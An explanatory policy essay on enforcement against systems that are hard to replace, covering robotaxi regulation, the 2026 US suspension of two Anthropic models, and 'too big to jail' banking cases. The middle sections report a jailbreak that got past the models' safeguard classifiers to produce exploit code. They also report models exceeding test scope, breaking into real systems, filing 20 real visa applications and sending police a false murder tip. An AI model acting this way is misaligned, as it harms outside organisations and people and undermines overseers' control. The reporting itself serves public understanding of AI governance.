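The update may also correct one cause of a dangerous behaviour but not another. Waymo changed its software, but in the January incident a person gave the car the wrong answer. Later updates can also introduce new faults, as Waymo's August 2025 release did, so a successful test of one version is weaker evidence about the next. By the arithmetic given earlier for AI models, a company would need about 3,000 independent encounters with stopped buses, and no violations, to show with 95% confidence that cars running even one version pass fewer than one bus in 1,000.

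Regulators can close an investigation without ruling out a defect. NHTSA ended its inquiry into Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car without anyone in the driver's seat, after Tesla had issued six updates. The agency warned in its closing statement, reproduced in Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

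### When California suspends and when it waits

Unlike NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need to operate in the state, and it can suspend them.

In October 2023, the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, with immediate effect. Three weeks earlier, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, in particular by failing at first to show officials the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. It never resumed driverless service, and General Motors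 stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The DMV treated Tesla more gently. In 2022 it accused the company of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the ruling but immediately stayed the manufacturing suspension, and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing before the sales suspension would begin. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

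Economic weight may explain why Tesla and Cruise were treated differently, but other differences between the cases could explain it on their own. Tesla's factory in Fremont employs about 20,000 people, whereas Cruise ran a few hundred robotaxis in a city with plenty of other transport. However, Cruise's car had badly injured someone, officials thought the company had hidden evidence, and there was no proven fix. Tesla's violation concerned the wording of its advertising, which it could change within weeks. The decision to stay the manufacturing suspension is the best evidence that economic weight mattered, but regulators may also have stayed it because misleading advertising has more to do with selling cars than with making them.

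A third case weakens the argument that size protects a company. In May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled all 3,871 and updated the software. It began returning to freeways in July, but by November its cars were entering construction zones again. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", although no one had been hurt in the latest construction-zone incidents. Waymo's fleet was by then much larger than Cruise's had ever been.

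The ban was narrower than the one on Cruise, however. Waymo, which was providing more than half a million trips a week, could still operate on ordinary streets. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV impose such targeted restrictions. The freeway ban is a compensating measure, a restriction that a regulator requires in exchange for letting a system stay in use. It has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) adds that before the ban is lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in a federal recall query it rests largely with the regulator.

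The three cases suggest that the violation, the evidence and the available remedy mattered more than the company's size, though size may still have influenced how much the DMV chose to restrict.

### Exemptions from federal vehicle standards

A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may violate federal safety standards however well it drives. Part 555 of the US vehicle safety regulations lets NHTSA exempt such vehicles temporarily, which is a waiver in the terms used earlier.

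A manufacturer can apply on four grounds:

| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause it substantial hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply | Up to three years; only for makers of no more than 10,000 vehicles a year |
| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard requires | Up to two years; 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |
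| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not unreasonably lower safety | Same as above |
| Overall safety | The standard prevents it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as those that comply | Same as above |

NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest. A manufacturer can apply for renewal.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox used the overall safety ground. It applied in August 2025 for exemption from eight standards, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). NHTSA approved a limited commercial service in July 2026.

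Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, met every applicable standard instead of applying for an exemption. It began commercial service in Austin in September 2026. NHTSA immediately opened an audit of about 1,000 Cybercabs and then ordered Tesla to answer questions under oath. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab lacks. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, says the 2,500-vehicle exemption limit does not apply to the car. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argues in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* that no reasonable interpretation would allow the Cybercab to comply.

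The rules may change before the dispute ends. NHTSA is simplifying the exemption process and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for self-driving cars, though Primary Ignition does not expect that change before 2028. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026) points out that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once NHTSA has revised the relevant standards. They would then no longer face the vehicle cap, the two-year limit or the duty to show in advance that the car is as safe as others. Unless the new standards tested the driving software, NHTSA would have to rely on finding the software's faults after the cars were on the road.

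## The 2026 US suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government suspended two Anthropic AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using a law written to control exports. Anthropic shut both down worldwide within hours of receiving the order, and public access to Fable 5 returned 19 days later. Car safety regulators, by contrast, usually leave a suspect system running while the manufacturer repairs it.

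### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break into a computer system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Fable 5 was for everyone else.

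Fable 5's most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the boundary would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

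### From the jailbreak to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower one within three days. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

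On Friday 12 June officials telephoned Anthropic, and the two sides disagree about what followed. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix a problem. A senior official said the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. Another official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

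Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its own US offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

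Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that the order was poorly suited to a cloud service because people can register with little more than an email address and disguise their location, and an American user could forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so the case shows that a government can stop a widely used model within hours. It is weaker evidence about critical systems, because Fable 5 was three days old and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. Officials might hesitate much longer before suspending a model that banks had spent a year building into their work.

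Some customers claimed serious damage. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, said the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Foreign governments were also alarmed. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron of France warned at that month's G7 summit that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the economies building on American AI and the companies selling it.

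### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government was worried because of how Anthropic had built the two products. If only the classifiers separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a good enough jailbreak would give the public Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Officials told Fox Business that this had happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

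Anthropic replied that, in its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

If these results are right, attackers could already get everything in Amazon's demonstration elsewhere, and an order to one American company did little to keep it from them. But the comparison covers only what Fable 5 produced in the demonstration. To learn whether the same technique could unlock something worse, testers would have to try it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it has not published results from such tests. The government has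 not published evidence that the technique exposed any.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

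CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers but has no power to restrict them. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's reason for acting is less clear, unless officials thought that even very strong safeguards were inadequate for a model this capable.

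CAISI's own account would help, but officials reportedly told it in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. The pause was either partial or short, because CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was public by July.

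Commerce may well have a documented safety finding on Fable 5, but nobody outside the government can check it or compare it with a published standard. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) and requested a reply by 26 June. They asked, among other things, whether the department had judged other models by the same test and what would persuade it to lift the order. According to reports, Kessler's testimony three weeks after that deadline covered procedure but did not explain the standard.

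### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. In effect, the letter was a waiver for users who needed the model.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first. Officials could vet the short list of organisations that would use it, which they could not do with Fable 5's users, and those organisations wanted the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers did. The exemption is the best evidence in this case that dependence on a model affected how the government enforced its order.

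Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion means a product reaches someone who should not have it. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

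By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how much more often. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and attackers can try others, so it shows that Anthropic fixed the reported fault but is much weaker evidence that Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. If Anthropic was right that the original jailbreak was harmless, its customers also have more of their legitimate requests blocked for little gain in safety.

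Anthropic promised the Commerce Department that it would look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised to let government testers try important new models and their safeguards before release, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

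These are compensating measures, and the government can enforce them by threatening new controls. But the two sides negotiated in private. As the Atlantic Council points out, the next developer can learn little from the agreement about how to avoid an order or get one lifted.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the AI industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

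| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work even of experts |
| Breadth | It helps only with narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
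| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Amazon's jailbreak would score low for capability gain and breadth on Anthropic's account, and high for both on the government's. The scale alone could not have settled the argument, but with it each side would have known what to test.

Anthropic has not said how the four scores in its proposal combine, or what total would justify withdrawing a model. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and most governments would want to act before then. The first criterion depends on what else is available, so a jailbreak's score would fall as rival models improved, even if the harm it could do stayed the same. The scale would also grade models made by some of the companies drafting it.

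### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce normally controls exports by publishing lists of items that need a licence. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement privately and immediately. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation under that act, covers items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

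The order also needed the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners living in the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an American engineer in Texas gives a controlled chip design to a French colleague, the law treats it as an export to France.

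Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and receives an answer from Anthropic's computers, but does not receive the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release", because BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as one. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and that advice is still on its website.

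In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks existing law does not cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write an agency's existing power into statute to prevent disputes about it.

The government has two main replies. The first is that foreign developers can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a process called distillation, so access can transfer some of what makes the model valuable. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes finished programs. The second, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained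 information needed to build, say, a tool for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including their help with cover letters and recipes.

The order had its strongest basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who could access the model weights. Even then, it could do harm by shutting out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

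Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay, which both examined the letter's terms, were more doubtful. They found it especially hard to explain how a rule about military intelligence in named countries could cover foreigners everywhere. But Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave the government some grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services.

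No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again. A short suspension is also hard to challenge because it may end before a judge can rule.

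### Voluntary review with export controls in reserve

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the security of government systems, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

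The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact, so Commerce could use export controls without violating it. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this instead of the open launch he had planned. Officials approved a wide release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that a company can hardly refuse such a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The centre consistently opposes the administration,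 and no explicit threat to OpenAI is on record, but the order of events supports this argument.

The delay also did far less harm than the June shutdown, because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6 and customers only had to wait. A government that holds back a model will usually do less harm if it acts before the launch.

On 4 August officials showed the finished rules for the voluntary reviews to a few companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not plan to publish them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it.

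Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might include these models later. An early check matters most for open-weight models, because the government cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because a published list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA could help attackers. Hiding the general criteria for restricting a model is harder to justify, since a developer cannot plan around a limit it has never seen. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a more immediate worry, that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October,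 when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

### After models broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its September 2026 account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, says staff had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their targets were real. Meta and Google confirmed intrusions by their own models, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

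These incidents caused unauthorised access to real systems, whereas no one has publicly identified a victim of the Fable 5 jailbreak. Yet the US government does not appear to have suspended any model over the incidents. One likely reason is that the fault lay partly in the test set-ups, which developers could fix without taking anything away from customers. Export controls would also have been a poor remedy for American companies' mistakes in their own laboratories. Officials may also have been reluctant to repeat June's disruption, particularly with several of the largest developers involved at once. They have not explained why they treated the cases differently, so how much each reason mattered is unknown.

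A formal response came in October, after Anthropic disclosed another incident. A model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber also reports, in *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, and that the company told them more than two months later.

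The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced days earlier, responded on 9 October by saying that AI companies must immediately disclose security incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

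A reporting duty of this kind depends heavily on trust, because a company that reports promptly gives officials the evidence they would need to restrict its model. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information if disclosures can trigger enforcement. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing the reporting process. Michael had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive a liar during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

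Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that voluntary company reports have not been enough and that the government needs to be able to investigate serious incidents. The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

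## Why enforcement weakens when a system is hard to replace

When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, customers could go back to older models. Withdrawing a system that hospitals, banks or power companies have spent years building into their work would be far more disruptive, and the company that makes it knows this. That affects both what an official should do about a fault and how hard the company tries to prevent the next one.

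### A simple calculation

Suppose a test reveals a serious fault in an AI system, and the developer needs T months to repair it. Each month, the fault has a probability p of causing an accident that does harm worth H. Leaving the system in use until it is repaired therefore causes harm worth p × H × T on average. Withdrawing it removes that risk but causes disruption worth D a month, or D × T in total.

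Suppose a faulty system has a 2% chance of causing an accident each month, an accident would cost $10 billion, and the repair takes three months. Leaving the system running during the repair has an expected cost of $600 million. If users have a substitute ready, withdrawing it might cost only $50 million a month, or $150 million in all. If they have no substitute and disruption costs $600 million a month, withdrawal costs $1.8 billion, three times as much as leaving the system running.

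An official may also be able to restrict the system, for instance by requiring a person to check its riskiest decisions. If, in the case with no substitute, this removes 80% of the risk and causes 10% of the disruption that withdrawal would, the remaining risk costs $120 million and the disruption $180 million. The total of $300 million is lower than the cost of either continued use or withdrawal.

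The best choice changes with the probability of an accident. With no substitute available, the three-month costs are:

| Monthly chance of an accident | Continued use | Restriction | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $30 million | $186 million | $1.8 billion |
| 2% | $600 million | $300 million | $1.8 billion |
| 10% | $3 billion | $780 million | $1.8 billion |
| 30% | $9 billion | $1.98 billion | $1.8 billion |

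For a system that is hard to replace, restriction is the cheapest choice when the monthly risk is between 0.75% and 27%, and withdrawal is cheapest only above 27%. If a substitute is ready and the same restriction is available, withdrawal becomes the cheapest choice at 2.25%. On these figures, an official should tolerate twelve times as much risk before withdrawing the system that is hard to replace.

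### Where the calculation breaks down

Officials rarely know p, the monthly chance of an accident. As shown earlier, hundreds of clean test results may not distinguish a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses from one that appears once in 10,000. Suppose an official thinks p is either 0.1% or 10%. If the official considers both equally likely, the average is about 5% and restriction is clearly the best choice. If the official gives the higher figure only a 1 in 20 chance, the average falls to about 0.6% and continued use becomes the best choice. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the official's guess about the odds.

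The disruption cost is also uncertain, partly because users often don't know what they depend on. *Systemically Important Technology* describes a reporter who spent six weeks in 2019 trying to avoid the biggest technology companies and found it virtually impossible because so many other services relied on them. The developer and its largest customers may have the best information about the disruption cost, but they also have a reason to exaggerate it.

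The formula also leaves out whether harm can be reversed. A withdrawn system can return within weeks if new tests clear it, but nobody can undo a fatal accident, which is a reason to act early and learn more afterwards. However, a withdrawal can also do permanent damage, for example if patients die while a hospital has no substitute or if the developer goes bankrupt.

When an accident could be catastrophic, a tiny difference in its probability can decide whether withdrawing the system is worthwhile. Suppose the worst accident would cost $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy, and withdrawal would cost $600 million. If the chance of that accident is one in 100,000 each month, continued use has an expected cost of $1 billion a month, so withdrawal is cheaper. If the chance is one in a million, which no existing test can distinguish from one in 100,000, the expected cost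 is $100 million a month and withdrawal looks wasteful.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to worst-case outcomes, because conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. This would help correct that bias, but it does not specify how much more weight to give, and an official who gave these outcomes enough weight could justify withdrawing almost any powerful model.

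Fear of blame can affect how officials weigh disruption against the risk of an accident. Disruption begins the day an official signs an enforcement order, and everyone knows who signed it. The accident may never happen, and if it does, the public may blame the developer. An official who worries about criticism therefore has a reason to count the disruption in full and hope the accident never happens. After a famous accident, officials may instead give too much weight to the risk of another.

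### How forbearance affects the next system

The calculation assumes the fault already exists. But developers decide how much to spend on safety before anyone finds a fault, and they can try to predict what the regulator will do.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. By then, protecting them is the better choice. The original policy was "time inconsistent", meaning that the government had a good reason to announce it but no longer had a good reason to carry it out once people had built.

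A regulator's threat to withdraw unsafe AI systems is useful while developers are still building them. Once hospitals depend on a faulty system, withdrawing it may do more harm than good, and a developer that foresees this has less reason to fear the threat.

Suppose a developer earns $300 million a month from a system and thinks that skimping on safety brings a one in five chance of a serious finding. If a finding would take the system off the market for three months, the expected loss is $180 million, and the developer should be willing to spend up to that amount to avoid it. If the developer expects only a restriction that cuts its revenue by a tenth for the same three months, the expected loss is $18 million.

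The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist governments usually rescued state enterprises that lost money, through subsidies, cheaper credit or lower taxes. He called this a "soft budget constraint" and argued that managers who expected a rescue had little reason to control costs. A regulator that keeps extending repair deadlines weakens a safety rule in much the same way.

Dependence can therefore be worth money to a developer. Each customer who would find it hard to leave raises D, and with it the amount of risk a regulator will tolerate. This can happen without the developer planning it, because customers build their work around useful products. But the regulator's added tolerance gives the developer one more reason to prefer long contracts and custom features over easy switching.

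When a regulator holds back from enforcement, a developer still has some reason to be careful, because it may lose customers or face lawsuits after an accident. But Kolt argues that these pressures are already too weak, because AI companies compete to build the most capable systems and are unlikely to pay for harm that spreads across society.

A regulator could withdraw a system despite the cost to show other developers that its threats are real. In the example with no substitute, withdrawal costs $1.5 billion more than restriction. If each similar fault would cost $300 million even under a well-chosen restriction, the withdrawal would have to prevent at least five such faults to recover the extra cost. Fining the company or charging its managers may be a cheaper deterrent, because users keep the system.

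### Officials who depend on the developer

A regulator may also come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call "regulatory capture". In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them. A rule that matters a great deal to a few companies may cost each member of the public very little, so the companies lobby much harder. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may hear the industry's arguments far more often than anyone else's.

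The US government also has its own interests in AI companies. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American AI laboratories "our shield against SI", the administration's term for AI. Bessent meant that the best protection against foreign AI was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He may be right, but an official who believes this will see any order that slows a leading laboratory as weakening national defence.

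Government ownership could also weaken enforcement, because ordering an AI developer to withdraw a system would reduce the value of the government's own shares in it. *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, from CBS News, reports that the federal government holds shares in companies including the chipmaker Intel, and that Trump would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, but worried about the legal problems. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump also spoke warmly of a partnership that would give the government part-ownership of AI companies. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. There is no public evidence that such a stake has changed a decision about AI safety.

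Regulators also depend on developers for evidence. Federal investigators had to ask Tesla for mileage data to judge whether its Autopilot update worked. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic provided the most detailed public comparison of the jailbreak with what other models could do. Neither company necessarily misled anyone, but a regulator that cannot check the evidence may have to accept a developer's estimates of both the risk and the cost of withdrawal.

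Prosecutors often rely on investigations that the suspect company pays for, and they reward honest cooperation with a lighter penalty. Werle argues in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* that this incentive is weaker for critical companies. If a company already expects a light penalty because of its importance, it gains little by handing over damaging evidence. Werle therefore wants the government to investigate such companies itself.

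### "Too big to jail" in banking

Banks are a good test of these ideas because governments have spent decades deciding how to punish companies whose collapse would hurt everyone else. A bank is "too big to fail" if the government would rescue it from bankruptcy, and "too big to jail" if prosecutors hold back because a conviction might destroy it.

Werle illustrates the effect on incentives with a bank that can make $500 million from an illegal scheme and has a 10% chance of being caught. A $5 billion fine would cancel the expected profit. But the managers know that officials think any fine of $2 billion or more would endanger the financial system, so they do not expect the bank to pay more than that. The expected fine is therefore $200 million, which leaves an expected profit of $300 million. If the managers do not fear prison, the fine will not deter them.

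The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave American prosecutors reason to be cautious. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm over its role in the failure of the energy company Enron. Andersen lost the right to audit public companies and collapsed within about two months, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm. The Justice Department responded by telling prosecutors to consider the side effects of convicting a company. They increasingly used deferred prosecution agreements, in which the government files charges but drops them later if the company pays a penalty and reforms.

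HSBC entered a deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, criminals had laundered at least $881 million in drug money through the bank's US subsidiary. HSBC had also processed about $660 million in payments that broke US sanctions. The bank forfeited $1.256 billion, paid $665 million in civil penalties and accepted five years of supervision, but prosecutors charged none of its employees.

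*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct the Justice Department's 2012 decision on HSBC. The department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. American bank regulators said a plea would force them to consider revoking the bank's US charter, and British officials warned that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. In November, Attorney General Eric Holder and senior colleagues offered a deferred prosecution agreement instead.

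The emails are good evidence that fear of disruption influenced the decision, but they do not prove that it was decisive. The Justice Department withheld its own records, and the authors worked for the administration's political opponents. Holder's testimony to the Senate in March 2013 that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute them" supports the authors' account, but two months later he told the House that banks were not too big to jail.

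Nobody seems to have carefully estimated the damage that enforcement would cause. The Justice Department asked the Treasury how a criminal case would affect the financial system, and the Treasury replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment. Prosecutors gave up a conviction to avoid damage that the Treasury could not measure.

HSBC's settlement was a restriction like the one in the worked example, because the bank stayed open under a monitor, but it was less effective than it looked. Under an early draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the whole year's bonus. After negotiations, the text provided only that senior executives "could" lose it. Several years later, the monitor found that compliance was still far from adequate and that some staff had resisted the reforms.

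The wider data give the theory only partial support. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, in *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016), found just four bank convictions between 2001 and 2012. The Swiss bank UBS made five criminal settlements or guilty pleas from 2009 to 2015. This repetition is what one would expect if banks had little fear of punishment, but a huge bank also has more opportunities to break the law, and prosecutors watch it more closely after the first offence.

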